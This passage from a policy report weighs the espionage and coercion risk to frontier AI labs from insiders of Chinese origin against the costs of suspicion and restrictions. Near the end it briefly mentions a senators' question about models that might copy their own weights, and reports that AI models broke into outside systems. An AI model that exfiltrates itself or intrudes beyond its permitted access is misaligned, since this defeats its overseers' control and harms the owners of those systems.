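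His population figures are a bigger problem for estimating the rate among AI engineers. He added each year's temporary visitors to each year's residents, so a tourist who spends a week in Florida counts as much as an engineer who works all year at a chip company. The rate for people with access to secrets must be higher. Excluding the arms cases, 85 people born in China committed commercial espionage over the thirty years. If, for illustration, all 85 had come from a steady pool of 200,000 China-born scientists and engineers at American companies, each person in that pool would have had about a 1 in 70,000 chance per year of spying and getting caught.

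CSIS, a Washington think tank, counted incidents instead of people. Its survey lists 224 publicly reported cases of Chinese espionage against the United States since 2000. It leaves out smuggling, spying on American firms inside China and more than 1,200 lawsuits over intellectual property. An entry may be a lone engineer or a hacking campaign that lasted for years, so the list can't be used to estimate one person's chance of being recruited or coerced. CSIS says Chinese officials usually recruit agents with sex or money. It also says that Chinese nationals in America are more susceptible to coercion if they have close relatives in China, but its breakdown of the incidents has no category for coercion through relatives.

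*Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (Kim, 2021) covers 276 people charged under the Act between 1996 and 2020. Kim, a lawyer, did the research with the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans. Prosecutors alleged that 46% of the defendants stole for someone in China and 42% for someone in the United States. Only 3% of the cases involved secrets from universities or other research institutions.

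### Undetected spies and extra scrutiny

All these counts miss spies who were never caught, so they understate how common spying is. Nowrasteh argues that the government keeps few of its discoveries secret, because arrests deter others and help to justify budgets. That may be right, but it applies only to spies the government has discovered. The undercount is probably worse for algorithmic secrets than for jet-engine parts, which have to get past customs.

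The number of FBI investigations doesn't show how many spies are missing from Nowrasteh's list. In January 2022 the FBI's director said that the bureau had more than 2,000 investigations into Chinese attempts to steal information and technology, and was opening a new one about every twelve hours, or some 730 a year, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2025). Nowrasteh's list gained about ten China-born spies a year between 2004 and 2019. Some of the difference must come from hackers in China, whom Nowrasteh didn't count, and some from spies the FBI suspected but couldn't charge. But many investigations presumably found nothing, and outsiders can't tell what share did.

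Extra scrutiny of one group makes spying look more common there relative to other groups. Suppose two groups of 100,000 engineers each include ten spies. If investigators watch the first group closely and catch six, but catch only two in the second, the first will look three times as prone to spying. Investigators may also accuse more innocent people in the group they watch closely, and those accusations make spying in that group look more common than it is.

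There is some evidence that prosecutors have wrongly charged Chinese defendants. Kim found that 26% of defendants with Asian names were not convicted of anything more serious than a false statement or a similar offence arising from the investigation itself, compared with 11% of defendants with Western names. Among Asian Americans it was about one in three, but that group included only about 70 people. Kim calls these defendants possibly innocent, but acknowledges that prosecutors also drop cases for other reasons, such as a judge excluding key evidence. He also had to infer ethnicity from names. The Justice Department issued press releases about 80% of defendants with Asian names and 51% of those with Western names, so newspaper readers would get an exaggerated idea of the difference between the two groups.

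Fang and Li (2021), in *Red Scare?*, tried to separate prejudice from a real difference in crime. They reasoned that if prosecutors demand equally strong evidence against everyone, cases against each group should fail about equally often. They found that 30.3% of closed cases against defendants with Chinese names ended in dismissal or acquittal, compared with 18.1% for everyone else. Prosecutors also charged the Chinese-named defendants with more counts of trade-secret theft on average (4.4 versus 2.6), but won convictions on about one count per person in both groups.

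That test has weaknesses. Even if prosecutors applied the same standard to everyone, they could lose more cases in one group because the other included more people whose guilt was obvious. Fang and Li tried to address this by looking separately at borderline cases, and got similar results. Fugitives are a harder problem, because 24 of the 33 in their data had Chinese names. If every fugitive had stood trial and lost, the failure rates would have been about 24% and 17%, a gap that could be due to chance. But flight doesn't prove guilt. Ellen Chen Yeh, a former Texas Instruments employee, stayed in China for years after her indictment, and a jury acquitted her of all charges when she stood trial in 2014.

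Prejudice on this scale could not explain Nowrasteh's whole gap. Without the arms cases, his rate for people born in China is about 42 times the rate for people born in America, and investigators are very unlikely to be 42 times as good at catching Chinese spies. Some of the gap must come from differences in jobs and age, because Chinese immigrants work in science and engineering unusually often, while the American-born population includes all American-born children and retirees. The fair comparison would be between Mei Zhao and an American-born colleague doing the same work. That difference is surely much smaller, but nobody has measured it.

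### One lab's risk

A small chance per person can still be a serious risk for a laboratory. Suppose that 300 people have access to a lab's most sensitive work, and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of becoming compromised, meaning that she passes secrets to a foreign state for any reason. The chance that all 300 stay loyal for a year is 0.999 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 74%. So the chance that at least one becomes compromised is about 26%. The table repeats the calculation for lower rates, all of them illustrative:

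| Chance per person per year | At least one case in a year | At least one case in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 78% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 14% |
| 1 in 70,000 | 0.4% | 2% |

The bottom row uses the rough rate at which engineers have been caught. The middle row assumes the true rate at a frontier lab is seven times as high, which would be the case if the authorities caught one spy in seven and AI engineers were no more attractive to a foreign state than other engineers. The top row assumes a rate 70 times as high, for example because the authorities catch one spy in seven and AI engineers are ten times as attractive to a foreign state as the average engineer. That seems possible given what these labs hold, but there is no evidence for that particular number.

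These calculations assume that each person's risk is independent. But an officer who recruits one engineer may ask her about her colleagues and approach them next. If cases cluster this way and the average risk per person stays the same, a lab is more likely to have no cases, but a lab that has one is more likely to have several.

These figures also include people who acted for reasons other than coercion. Yu Long, an engineer at an American aerospace company, had applied to the Thousand Talents Program, and ITIF reports that the Chinese side asked for documents from his work to support the claims in his application. In 2014, agents arrested him after he tried to fly to China with papers on fighter-jet engines. He said he wanted to help China develop its own aircraft engines, and he seems to have wanted to further his career too. ITIF describes no threat. If one compromised person in ten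 acted under threat, a lab in the top row would face about a 3% chance each year of having a coerced insider.

### Finding the compromised person

Even if a security team knows that someone in a large workforce is compromised, it is hard to identify who. Suppose that 10 of the 10,000 people across the industry are compromised, and a screening test catches 9 of them. The test also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,990, or about 500 people. Of the roughly 509 people flagged, fewer than 2 in every 100 are compromised.

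Someone the test flags is about eighteen times as likely to be compromised as an employee picked at random, so a flag could be a reason to investigate further, but it would be a very bad reason to fire her. For half of the people flagged to be compromised, the test would have to wrongly flag fewer than one innocent person in 1,000, and it is hard to think of a background check that accurate.

Using origin as the test gives far worse results. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 workers studied in China, including 6 of the 10 who are compromised. That share is close to the 62% of people on Nowrasteh's list of spies for China who were born there. A lab that treated all 2,000 as suspects would be right about 6 of them, or 3 in 1,000. It would wrongly suspect the other 1,994 and miss the four compromised workers who studied elsewhere. In this example, people who studied in China are six times as likely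 to be compromised as their colleagues, but a manager who learns that Zhao studied in Hangzhou still has hardly any reason to suspect her.

Nationality can help predict espionage across a whole population, as CSIS says, but it is nearly useless for judging one employee. CSIS also says that ethnicity does not predict espionage and that Americans of Chinese descent are very unlikely to be recruited. Nowrasteh's figures are consistent with this. Five of the 583 American-born spies, or 0.9%, were ethnically Chinese, slightly less than the ethnic Chinese share of the population.

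Officials in Beijing also recruit people who are not Chinese. Nowrasteh lists 276 people who spied for China, of whom 65 were born in the United States. Most of those 65 were white. One was Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer who tried to pass defence secrets to a Chinese agent. A lab that watched only its Chinese staff would not be watching someone like him.

### How much one insider could give away

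Fear of a single insider is more justified in AI than in most industries because an algorithmic secret can be short and very valuable. Suppose Zhao's team has found a way to cut the cost of a billion-dollar training run by a fifth. The method would be worth $200 million to anyone planning a similar run, and she might be able to explain it in ten minutes.

*Lock Down the Labs*, a 2024 essay from *Situational Awareness* by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that AI companies were already developing key algorithmic secrets but protecting them only about as well as an ordinary start-up would. Some labs have probably improved their security since then. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a 2026 report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, concludes that protecting such insights may require limits on remote work, travel and communication,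 and that the right level of protection depends on the insight and on who might want it.

East Germany's spying on West German industry suggests how valuable a few secrets can be. Nowrasteh describes a study by the economists Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson, who matched the information informants sent home with the industries it came from. They estimated that without the espionage, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. A small number of high-quality reports produced most of the gain, which was largest in industries already close to the West German level.

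The benefits of East Germany's espionage later fell almost to nothing because the stolen technology had become too advanced for the country's factories. One of the best spies asked his case officer why the country couldn't use what he was sending. China's leading AI companies don't have that problem, and the East German evidence suggests that espionage most helps companies like them, which are already close to the technological frontier.

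But a secret loses value over time. If a laboratory in Hangzhou would have found the same method within six months, Zhao's ten minutes saved it at most six months. That gain could be large if the method leads to other discoveries, or very small if the laboratory lacks the chips to use it.

### Other ways to get the same knowledge

A state that wants American AI technology has several alternatives to threatening an engineer's parents:

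| Route | What it can provide | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Model weights, code and internal documents | The lab may detect it or have strong defences |
| Distillation | Much of what a finished model can do | Does not directly reveal how the lab trained it |
| Hiring | A person's skill and experience | The person has to want the job |
| Published papers and open models | Methods that anyone may use | Labs keep many of their best methods secret |
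| A coerced insider | Unpublished methods and the reasons behind them | She may lie, leave things out or report the threat |

Hacking has the longest record of any route. CSIS calls it China's preferred mode of espionage and found hacking in 46% of the incidents where it could identify the culprit and the motive. In an attack that Google disclosed in 2010, hackers in China stole parts of the company's source code and targeted several dozen other firms. ITIF traces the break-in to a Google employee who clicked a link in a message. The hackers needed only one careless employee, who is much easier to find than one they can force to betray the company.

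Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Feith told Congress that, according to the White House, foreign groups, mainly in China, were doing this through tens of thousands of proxy accounts. He warned that they might reproduce important abilities without stealing a model's weights. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that distillation clearly helps Chinese companies but that several other factors matter at least as much. She listed insiders and hacking among the threats to American labs. She also said that Chinese AI scientists are innovative and that policymakers would be mistaken to assume their progress comes only from theft.

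Hiring may be the best substitute for coercion, because it is usually legal and a willing employee stays to help. If a method doesn't work the first time, she can look at the code and explain what went wrong, whereas a frightened informant may answer one message and then stop replying. The ten researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up who left for Chinese institutions took their skills with them.

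These alternatives reduce what coercion adds. If a Chinese company already has an 80% chance of learning a certain method within a year, by theft or by working it out, even a perfectly reliable informant can raise that chance by only 20 percentage points. If the chance is 20%, she can raise it by up to 80 points. People who disagree about how much coercion matters may therefore disagree about how likely the company is to learn the method anyway. This also poses a problem for the Gladstone report's advice to assume that China already has the labs' secrets. If it does, it would gain little by coercing someone to reveal them, though it would still want next year's secrets.

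Coercing an insider is most useful for getting information that is hard to get through distillation or hacking. Distilling a model doesn't reveal which experiments failed, and a hacker who steals the code may not understand why the engineers wrote it that way. An insider can also help with the other routes. ITIF describes employees who give other Chinese operatives access, and an engineer's password could save a hacking team months of work.

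The balance between these routes will change as labs and governments respond. Nowrasteh expects that if the United States kept Chinese immigrants out, China would recruit more people born elsewhere and do more hacking. If labs made their networks very hard to break into, foreign intelligence services could shift from hacking to recruitment, since they would have more reason to approach lab staff, wherever those people were born.

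## What do suspicion and restrictions cost?

If American institutions treat Chinese-origin researchers as a risk, some may leave, avoid federal grants, drop projects with colleagues in China or never come. Most research on these losses covers universities in the years around 2018, when the NIH inquiries and the China Initiative began. There is much less evidence about AI companies.

### Departures to China

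Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, estimated departures from the affiliations on more than 2.3 million scientific papers. They identified Chinese scientists by 832 common surnames. A scientist counted as having left if her first paper gave an American affiliation and she later published from China and no longer from the United States. Their yearly counts include these:

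| Field | 2015 | 2018 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering and computer science | 110 | 196 | 298 |
| Mathematics and physical science | 279 | 416 | 639 |
| Life science | 294 | 393 | 478 |
| Social sciences and others | 32 | 57 | 75 |
| Total | 715 | 1,062 | 1,490 |

Xie and colleagues write that the rise in departures sped up after 2018. Departures increased by 428 over the next three years, compared with 347 over the previous three, but the percentage increase fell from 49% to 40%. The estimated effect of the China Initiative therefore depends on what would have happened without it. If departures had kept rising by 347 every three years, the initiative would account for about 80 extra departures in 2021, but it would account for none if they had kept rising by 49%.

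Chinese universities also had more money and better jobs to offer in those years. The pandemic made travel difficult in 2020, which may have pushed some moves into 2021, when most of the increase after 2018 occurred. The method misses anyone who joined a Chinese company and stopped publishing, which is a serious gap for AI.

A longer series shows no surge in departures. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) matched people who earned American science and engineering doctorates between 1980 and 2019 with their later papers. About 10% had left the country within five years and 25% within fifteen, and these rates had been stable for decades. Among graduates whose dissertations concerned AI, between 20% and 30% had left within fifteen years. But the study combines all nationalities, so a fall in departures among other graduates could hide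 a rise among Chinese graduates, and it doesn't cover anyone who graduated after 2019.

*Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) draws a gloomier conclusion about computer science. It counts 1,078 professors of Chinese descent in American departments and finds that about half had been there for seven years or less, which it treats as a sign that tensions have damaged the older generation. That doesn't follow, because the same data show the group growing by about 10% a year, and any group growing at that rate will have hired 49% of its members in the past seven years even if nobody leaves.

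### Fear among professors

Between December 2021 and March 2022, Xie and colleagues also surveyed 1,304 professors of Chinese origin for the Asian American Scholar Forum, which scholars founded after the arrest of the MIT engineer Gang Chen. Seventy-two percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Of those who had received federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more.

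Eighty-four percent of the people avoiding grants said they might face legal liability for a mistake on a form, and 66% worried that their work with Chinese colleagues would bring them under suspicion. Professors of engineering and computer science were more likely than others to consider avoiding grants.

These percentages are probably too high. The forum sent its invitations through its own members and Chinese-American professional associations, and people who felt the initiative had harmed them had more reason to answer. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that two other surveys gave similar results, but those surveys could have had the same bias. The pandemic also increased hostility towards Asian Americans. When asked why they felt unsafe, 65% of respondents cited anti-Asian hate and violence, almost as many as the 67% who cited government investigations.

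It is also unclear how many people acted on their fears. Xie and colleagues write that the vast majority prefer to stay, and 89% of respondents wanted to contribute to American leadership in science. As a sign that people did stop applying for grants, the researchers cite a 28% fall in NSF applications among Asian American scientists from 2011 to 2020, compared with 17% overall. But most of those years came before the initiative.

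Thirty-seven percent of respondents said they felt unsafe because the American or Chinese government might retaliate against their family, friends or collaborators. The question combined both governments and all three groups, so the result doesn't show how many feared pressure through relatives, such as a police visit to their parents.

### Lost research

In *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) examined whether the NIH inquiries had harmed scientists' published work. They compared 35,140 American life scientists who had written papers with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 who had worked with people in other foreign countries but not in China. If the inquiries did harm, the first group should have fallen behind the second after 2018.

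Citations fell in both groups, because newer papers have had less time to collect them, but they fell about 9% further for the scientists with Chinese collaborators. After adjusting for earlier productivity and other differences, Jia and colleagues estimated the gap at about 10%. The number of papers fell by only about 2%. The researchers can't tell whether the papers were worse or whether other scientists had become less willing to cite them.

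The gap opened in 2019, before the pandemic, and remained when the researchers left out papers about COVID-19. It was larger in fields that depended more on NIH money, which supports their explanation. Still, China's long border closures must have been harder on people with collaborators there than on people with collaborators in Germany, and the study can't fully separate the effect of the inquiries from that of other problems between the United States and China after 2018.

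The researchers also interviewed 12 scientists. Two had lost their NIH funding for several years, and one of them had nearly closed the laboratory. Others had dropped Chinese partners because a reporting mistake now seemed too dangerous. They lost equipment, students and sometimes what they considered their best line of research as a result. Scientists who were not of Chinese descent also lost out. Overall, citations fell about as much for scientists without Asian surnames as for those with them.

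A National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, described in Fortune (2024), looked beyond the life sciences at where students went, how productive scientists were, and how often they used work from the other country. It too concluded that the tensions were hindering scientific cooperation.

None of this gives a figure for AI companies. Engineers at frontier labs don't apply for NIH grants, and their employers probably wouldn't let them write papers with a group in Beijing. The 10% figure is a reasonable warning that investigations can harm university research, including in the departments that train future AI engineers.

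### Fewer people arriving

Sheehan and Zhuang followed 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who were in the United States in 2019, and 87 have stayed. Sheehan told Nikkei Asia that this was "honestly quite surprising". He and Zhuang had heard from engineers whose phones and laptops US customs officers had searched, and many researchers described a cloud of suspicion over their work.

According to the Carnegie Endowment, the share of Chinese-origin researchers at the NeurIPS conference who work in China rose from 57% in 2022 to 69% in 2025. Carnegie attributes the rise to more jobs in China's AI industry and tighter American visa rules, especially for graduate students in science and engineering. The data can't show how much each factor contributed.

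A fall in arrivals can easily matter more than a rise in departures. If 13 in 100 people leave over six years, about 2.3% leave each year. Suppose a pool of 1,000 researchers loses 23 a year at that rate and gains 100 newcomers. Doubling departures would remove another 23 people a year, while halving arrivals would mean 50 fewer newcomers. The retention rate would still look excellent for several years after arrivals fell.

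The student figures are consistent with this. The number of Chinese students in the United States peaked at about 373,000 in 2019–20 and has fallen every year since, according to 凤凰网's *赴美留学生正在减少，多国学子开始转投中国* (2026). By 2025–26 it was 254,458, about a third lower, according to the Institute of International Education's *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students in 2025-2026 School Year* (2026). The government issued 28% fewer student visas to Chinese citizens in 2025 than in 2024, according to Alexander's *International enrollment in American higher ed declined in 2025* (2026).

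Suspicion of China explains only part of this. Visas for Indian students fell by 56.6% in the same year, twice as steeply, although Indian students are rarely suspected of spying for China. The number of new foreign students fell by another 15% in autumn 2026. The reasons universities gave included visa problems, travel restrictions, cost and competition from other countries, according to The Korea Times' *New international student enrollments in US plunge 15%* (2026). The long decline in Chinese student numbers began with the pandemic, and China has built many good universities of its own.

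Doctoral students matter most for AI, and their number, from all countries combined, rose by 3% in 2025–26, while the number of master's students fell by 22%. That growth may not last, because in October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security proposed charging universities $70,000 for each student who applies for the first time to work after graduating under Optional Practical Training, which is how many foreign graduates get their first American job. If the rule takes effect, a lab could still afford to bring in a top researcher, but a university may well refuse to pay for an unknown graduate who might become one.

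### Have AI researchers left because of suspicion?

The best-known case is Yao Shunyu, a physicist who joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on its Claude models, and resigned in September 2025. Yao (2025), in *My infant year as an AI researcher*, attributes about 40% of his decision to the company's "anti-china statements", especially a public announcement that called China an adversarial nation. He disagreed with it and thought most of his colleagues would too, but he saw no way to stay. The other 60% involved internal matters that he said he could not disclose.

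Yao objected to what Anthropic said about his country, and did not say that anyone at the company had suspected him of anything. He joined Google DeepMind ten days later rather than going to China, so his departure from Anthropic was not a loss to the American industry. People sometimes confuse him with another Yao Shunyu, who used to work at OpenAI and is now at the Chinese company Tencent. Tech Buzz China's *YAO Shunyu (Stanford physics)* (2026) confirms that they are different people.

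Song-Chun Zhu had reportedly joined a talent program ten years before he moved from UCLA to Beijing, which weakens the case that the China Initiative drove him out. Xie and colleagues present his move as part of an exodus that the Initiative caused, and cite a Chinese article that thanked Donald Trump for sending scientists like Zhu home. Zhu may have disliked the atmosphere in America but left mainly because Beijing offered him an institute to run.

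The causes of more recent departures are just as hard to identify. South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) reports that dozens of scientists had left for China by July. Two of the ten it profiles, Ling Haibin and Liang Jie, work on AI or computer vision. The reasons it gives for the whole group include poor funding and a lack of chances for Chinese academics to lead projects. Being passed over for leadership may well involve prejudice, but it is not the same as being suspected of spying.

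No researcher in these accounts left a frontier lab because managers suspected her personally, or turned down a job at one for fear of being suspected. Such people would have little reason to announce it, and nobody has counted refused offers. Metz and Tan wrote in November 2025 that Chinese researchers were still driving important American AI research despite growing anti-China sentiment in Silicon Valley. So far, suspicion seems to have driven few researchers out of the labs. It may have kept more from joining, but the evidence for that is the general fall in arrivals, which has several causes.

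### Does suspicion help recruiters?

Some critics of the investigations argue that they help China recruit scientists. A scientist who loses her grant or job in America is easier to hire, and one who expects to lose either may consider offers she would once have ignored.

Charles Lieber's move to Shenzhen fits this argument, but Anming Hu and Feng Tao stayed in the United States after their prosecutions failed, and XiaoFeng Wang went to Singapore. Jia and colleagues studied larger groups and found what they call suggestive evidence that scientists with Chinese collaborators became more likely than others to leave the United States after 2018, though few moved.

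Even a few departures can matter, depending on who leaves. Of the ten researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who went to Chinese institutions, two founded companies, two took leading jobs at large technology firms and five became professors at top universities. One founder, Yang Zhilin, started Moonshot AI, whose models many American start-ups now use. Sheehan and Zhuang don't say that suspicion made him leave, and the chance to run his own company seems like enough of a reason.

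A second argument is that suspicion and restrictions may discourage researchers from reporting threats. Suppose an officer has visited Mei Zhao's parents in Hangzhou and asked about her work. If she believes that her employer will take away her access or that the FBI will open a file on her, she has good reason to tell nobody about the pressure. Such fears could greatly reduce a lab's chance of learning about threats to its staff. If an officer approaches five people at a lab and each has an independent 50% chance of reporting it, the lab has a 97% chance of hearing from at least one of them. If fear cuts each person's chance of reporting to 10%, the lab's chance falls to 41%.

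Those chances are invented, and no study has asked AI researchers whether they would report a threat, so the evidence comes from other groups. Most of the dissidents ICIJ interviewed had not reported the threats they received. In Xie and colleagues' survey, 31% of respondents said they felt unsafe because other people might report their words or actions to the American or Chinese government. People who worry about being reported seem unlikely to volunteer that a Chinese official has contacted them.

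NIH's director at the time, Monica Bertagnolli, eventually acknowledged that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian researchers and promised to repair relations with them, according to *Pandora's Box*. Some scientists thought her statement didn't go far enough.

### The case for tighter limits

People can accept most of this and still want tighter limits. They argue that if a single leak could erase a lab's lead, preventing one is worth losing some good researchers. In discussing Jia and colleagues' results, CSIS makes the general point that cutting China's access to American research may be desirable for national security whatever the wider effects, but that policymakers should know what those effects are.

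Part of this argument is well supported, because algorithmic secrets are easy to pass on and East German industry gained a lot from espionage. The claim that one leak could erase a lead has much less support. For example, nobody has shown that any Chinese company got ahead because of the files Linwei Ding copied.

Suppose that a lab is six months ahead of its closest Chinese rival, that one compromised insider would wipe out the whole lead, and that the lab considers excluding all its Chinese-origin staff. In the earlier example of a team of 300, the most pessimistic rate gave a 26% chance of a compromised insider in a given year. If the exclusion removed that entire risk, it would save about 1.6 months of lead a year on average, so it would be worth doing only if losing those people slowed the lab by less than about 13%. At the middle rate, which gave a 3% chance, the limit would be 1.5%.

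Chinese-origin staff may be anywhere from 15% to half of the people with access to a lab's important work, so it is hard to believe that losing them would slow the lab so little. Excluding them would also leave the risk from hackers and other employees. But anyone who thinks a leak could itself be catastrophic, for example by giving a hostile army a dangerous model, would see a slower lab as a minor drawback and would not judge the policy by the months of lead it gains or loses.

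Limits on students work differently, because a student arriving from Beijing doesn't yet know any lab's secrets. Keeping her out prevents her from learning them, but the United States loses her work years later, when she is training models somewhere else. Damien Ma, who led Carnegie's study, thinks that loss is too great. He has called for the repeal of a presidential order from Trump's first term that restricts the entry of Chinese graduate students, because America's rapid progress in AI depends so heavily on people from China, according to 凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026).

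Simon (2026) adds that broad restrictions push China to build up its own research faster. His brief, *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, was written for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a less confrontational foreign policy. His claim is plausible, but China was spending heavily on its universities long before the restrictions, and Simon does not estimate how much they sped up its research. He accepts that intellectual property theft is a real problem and that sensitive fields need tighter controls, so his objection is to restrictions on a whole nationality.

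The record of the China Initiative does not settle whether it was worthwhile. In an editorial, *The China Initiative must end*, Thorp (2022), the editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, argued that there was "scant evidence" that the wrongdoing the initiative uncovered had justified the expense and distress. Its defenders could reply that some scientists must have disclosed a second job, or turned down a bad contract, because they had read about Lieber's prosecution. That is probably true, but nobody has measured how often it happened.

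Dismissing people on suspicion also makes leaks harder to detect, a drawback that supporters of tighter limits tend to leave out. An engineer who loses her job at a frontier lab takes her knowledge with her, and her old employer can no longer notice if she passes it on.

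## How can laboratories and governments reduce the risk?

The American government's detailed rules about foreign talent programs apply to research it funds through grants. A company that trains AI models with investors' money is mostly outside those rules, so it largely decides for itself how to screen staff and who may access what.

### Rules for federally funded research

On 14 January 2021, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), which ordered federal agencies to learn more about the foreign ties of the researchers they fund. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025) reports that in fiscal year 2018 most of these agencies did not require applicants to disclose non-financial conflicts of interest. A professor with free use of a laboratory and students in Wuhan might therefore have had nothing to report. A law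 passed around the same time as the memorandum required applicants to list all their research support, including in-kind support. Universities that receive more than $50 million a year in federal science funding must also run research security programs.

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 bans malign foreign talent recruitment programs. These are arrangements that include an abusive term, such as a duty of secrecy, and have a sponsor that is in a country of concern or on a US list. According to NBER's *Definition of MFTRPs According to the Chips & Science Act of 2022*, an arrangement can count even if the foreign government did not sponsor it directly. The U.S. Code bars agencies from funding any proposal that includes a covered researcher who takes part in such a program, so a whole team can lose its grant because of one member's contract.

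Researchers now have to certify that they are not part of these programs. At NIH, each senior member of a project signs a standard sentence ending "I am not a party to a malign foreign talent recruitment program", as quoted in Granted AI's *NIH MFTRP Certification*. Since mid-2025, NSF has required lead researchers to certify this every year for awards made on or after 20 May 2024, according to Marshall University's *NSF Malign Foreign Talent Recruitment Program (MFTRP) Certification Requirements*.

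The signed certification is probably most useful in court, since a spy would sign it too. Prosecutors have done much better with false answers to direct questions than with omissions from forms, and the certification gives them a direct answer. Because it goes to an agency that can still suspend the grant, a false certification may also be easier to prove material than the blank section in Feng Tao's case.

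Several agencies tightened their checks in 2025 and 2026. NSF began assessing proposals and awards for undisclosed foreign ties in October 2025, and grant holders must now keep documents on any foreign posts, according to NDSU's *Federal Implementation of Research Security Policies*. AIP's *The Week of July 13, 2026* reported that NSF would bar spending its money on research with entities that the Defense Department and other agencies consider security risks, including many Chinese companies. In *New NSF Policy on Collaborations With Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks*, Steptoe expected the rule to take effect in the fiscal year beginning 1 October.

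Congress turned down a broader measure, the SAFE Research Act, which the House had put in its 2026 defence bill. The act would have stopped federal research agencies from supporting people who had collaborated with "foreign adversaries" in the previous five years. The University of Washington's *FY26 NDAA Conference Bill is Released* (2025) says that collaboration could have included work with graduate students from certain countries. A professor could therefore have lost funding over a student she had legally supervised in 2022. More than 750 scholars signed a letter about the proposal, according to the Asian American Scholar Forum's *Victory for American Research* (2025), and negotiators left the act out of the final bill in December 2025.

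All these rules concern research that scientists usually mean to publish. In 1985 President Reagan set the policy that the results of such research should stay open and that the government should classify anything it needs to keep secret. Agencies therefore review researchers' relationships rather than restrict their results. A frontier lab needs to protect its results, but it could still borrow from universities. Boston University forbids all its researchers to join malign programs, whoever pays for their work, and a lab could put the same ban in its employment contracts.

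### What applies at a private lab

US export law applies even within a private company. If an engineer in San Francisco shows controlled technology to a colleague who is a Chinese citizen, the law treats this as an export to China, called a "deemed export", and the company may need a licence first. The rule doesn't apply if the colleague is also an American citizen or holds a green card.

The rule applies only to technology that the government controls. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that "technology" in this context means information needed to develop, produce or use another item. The Biden administration extended the controls to the weights of some advanced models in January 2025, but the Trump administration adopted a policy of not enforcing the extension. A lab can therefore probably share most unpublished training methods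 with a colleague on a work visa without asking permission.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department briefly imposed a much stricter rule. On 12 June it told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Fable and Mythos models, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. The government was concerned that someone had found a way around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities, not that Anthropic employed spies. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for all customers. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company disputed the finding but said it would comply.

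Two weeks later the department exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the rule for Mythos 5, the more restricted model. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, DW reported.

The legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce had issued three opinions saying that remote use of software is not an export, and that Congress was considering a bill to let the department control such use. The department also relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but applied the order to foreigners from every country. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the order's breadth unprecedented. A customer with employees in Canada sued.

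The episode is the closest thing so far to a test of exclusion by nationality at a frontier lab, but it was a poor test because it lasted less than three weeks and can't show whether fewer secrets would have leaked. Such a rule did prove hard to apply quickly in a company that had never sorted people by citizenship. One critic told Bloomberg Government that blunt restrictions could "slow patching, fracture teams" and push people into less transparent workarounds (*Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*).

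A lab that wanted to exclude Chinese staff on its own initiative would also have to deal with discrimination law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to reject or fire people because of their national origin, and it protects noncitizens working in the United States. The Supreme Court held in 1973 that the act doesn't by itself forbid a preference for American citizens. But a lab that hired citizens of India and rejected citizens of China would be choosing between foreign countries, which would be much harder to defend. The Immigration and Nationality Act also forbids hiring and firing by citizenship status. That ban protects citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many green-card holders, but not people on temporary work visas.

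Both laws have security exceptions that depend on government requirements. An employer may turn down someone who can't meet a security requirement that the government has set for the job, and it may require citizenship where a law, an executive order or a government contract demands it. An employer's own fear of Beijing doesn't meet either exception. If Congress or the president wants labs to exclude Chinese citizens from ordinary commercial work, one of them will probably have to order it.

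### The letters to nine companies

In an April 2026 letter, Senators Grassley and Banks asked nine AI companies how many Chinese nationals they employed and which roles, if any, were too sensitive for Chinese nationals to hold. No company appears to have published a reply, perhaps partly because publicly naming such roles might provide evidence for a discrimination lawsuit.

The full letter, published by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, contains nine questions. The senators asked whether each company believed it could protect its weights from Chinese thieves, whether it would tell the government about a theft, and what it would do if one of its models tried to copy its own weights or send sensitive information to China. The letter sets a deadline of 26 May, although Axios reported 20 May.

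Senator Jim Banks (2026) wrote again in August, this time to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, after OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into outside systems. He recommended stronger security for unreleased models and better protection against Chinese theft.

### Five ways to reduce the risk

The measures that labs and governments could take differ in what they stop and who pays for them:

| Measure | What it can stop | Who bears the cost | Evidence |
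|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion by nationality | Leaks by citizens of the excluded country | Everyone with that passport, and the lab that loses them | No measured effect on leaks |
| Individual vetting | Hiring people with hidden posts or business interests | Applicants, especially those with long careers abroad | Good at finding hidden posts in the NIH cases, untested against coercion |
| Access limits for everyone | Theft by anyone outside a small group | All researchers, through slower work | Linwei Ding's case shows the danger of wide access |
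| Monitoring | Copying of files | All staff, through lost privacy | Google caught Ding, but late |
| Help for staff under pressure | Threats that would otherwise stay secret | Mainly the company, in money | No published trial at an AI lab |

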